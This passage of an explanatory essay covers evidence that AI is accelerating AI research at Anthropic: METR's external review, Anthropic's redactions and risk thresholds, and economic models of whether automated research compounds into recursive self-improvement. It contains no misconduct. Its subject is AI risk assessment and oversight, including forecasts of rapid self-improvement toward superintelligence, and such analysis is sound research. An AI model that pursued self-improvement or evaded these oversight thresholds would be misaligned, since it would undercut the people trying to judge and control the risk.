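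When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or that other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. METR studied only one company from the inside, so we can't infer from a doubling there whether Anthropic is pulling away from OpenAI or Google, which also use AI in their research.

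Mowshowitz notes that the released models alone could fit steady progress with one jump, when Anthropic introduced Mythos. Adding recent unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made the one-jump explanation hard to defend. People who see only released models may therefore notice an acceleration only months after it starts.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI's own help accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

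METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing evidence included the reasoning about bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check some of METR's most important judgements. METR adds that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations.

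The cuts also suggest that gains could spread to rivals. If rivals couldn't use the information, Anthropic would have little commercial reason to hide it. The company apparently keeps its methods secret, as in the local scenario, because it believes they would work elsewhere, as in the distributed one. The size of its lead then depends partly on how well it keeps secrets.

Secrecy also makes it harder for the public to judge the risk. Anthropic said in its public August report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic reportedly considered a higher figure plausible, but thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.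 In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration with two conditions, which Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the cause must plausibly be AI doing that research rather than growth in computing or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought its findings already met both conditions.

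On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It was judging by its overall pace and by the abilities it expected later models to have, and not by how its existing models had performed. A day earlier, it had reported that its new model, Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, though this was uncertain. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the report assessed one existing model, whereas the statement to investors was a forecast about the company's research as a whole.

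The acceleration surprised some specialists. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who builds models of AI progress, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The acceleration also makes Amodei's call to slow down awkward. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic makes recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan in its prospectus, warns that it will lose to its rivals without it, and rules out slowing down alone. Fear that others will catch up is one reason the leader is speeding up.

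### Whether automated research would speed itself up

Doubling the rate of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Suppose half of ordinary progress comes from training models on more computing power and half from better methods. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double total progress, since 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the pace of progress in methods grows with the square root of labour, so tripling that pace takes nine times the labour.

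Cotra uses similar reasoning to estimate four to nine times. Easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra's final guess is that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Staff informally report about twelve times. Cotra compares a tenfold gain to giving each researcher ten days of work for every day that passes outside, which would help much more than having ten times as many colleagues.

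Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks METR gives AI too much of the credit. METR ruled out growth in the computing used for training, but Tadepalli argues that a company with more productive researchers would also buy more computing for their experiments. The post uses a formula from Greenblatt in which the pace of progress in software is proportional to

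(labour)⁰·⁵⁵ × (research computing)⁰·⁴⁵.

To double the pace, labour has to become about 3.5 times as productive if research computing stays the same, but only twice as productive if research computing also doubles. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half after accounting for the extra computing. Part of this disagreement is about how to assign credit, since Anthropic may have bought the extra computing only because AI gave it more ideas worth testing.

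Kwa, another researcher at METR, considers what happens if coding gets faster but the rest of the work doesn't. As in Jones's weak-links model, if the other work originally took half the time and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of it, even instant coding could only double output. Anthropic reports an eightfold increase, so either the other work has sped up too, or a typical piece of code now needs less of it, perhaps because engineers use code for less important things. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

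In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in work for the research group Forethought, suggested that whether each round of improvement would make the next one faster depends on whether AI researchers improve quickly enough to offset the growing difficulty of the problems. Let *r* be the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort to date doubles. If software that is twice as good does research twice as fast, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. At *r* = 1.2, each takes 89% of the previous time, and after ten doublings progress is about three times as fast. At *r* = 0.8, each takes 19% longer, and after ten doublings progress is almost six times slower.

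Eth and Davidson thought the evidence made a value above 1 quite likely. Later in 2025, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated a 60% chance that full automation of AI research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years. These forecasts assume that software improves on a roughly fixed stock of chips, so they depend heavily on whether researchers can make this progress without running more experiments.

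Writing for Epoch AI in 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted this, arguing that research needs equipment and experiments as well as thought. The formula in Tadepalli's post may overstate the gains from extra labour, because it assumes that enough labour can always make up for a shortage of computing. Suppose instead that the speed of research is the harmonic mean of labour and computing, 2/(1/*N* + 1/*C*), where *N* is the amount of labour and *C* the amount of computing. If *C* stays at 1 while *N* rises from 1 to 100, research becomes only 1.98 times as fast, and no amount of labour can make it more than twice as fast. Under the square-root rule, the same increase in labour makes research ten times as fast.

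In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI developers to estimate how easily researchers and computing can replace each other. They found that the two could do so easily in one version of the analysis, but hardly at all in another that allowed for the rising cost of experiments on the largest models. The data were not enough to determine whether an explosion in software progress would happen.

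In 2026, AI seems to have sped up research a good deal without hitting an obvious limit, which counts against the strongest form of the bottleneck argument. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. But one year is a short record, and Anthropic was buying more chips throughout. Anthropic itself says full recursive self-improvement is not inevitable.

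How far a leader could get ahead also depends on how important computing is to progress. If progress depends mostly on ideas, a rival can close much of the gap by hiring one of the leader's researchers. But if it depends mostly on experiments, the rival also needs the chips to run them, and it can't copy a data centre the way it can copy ideas.
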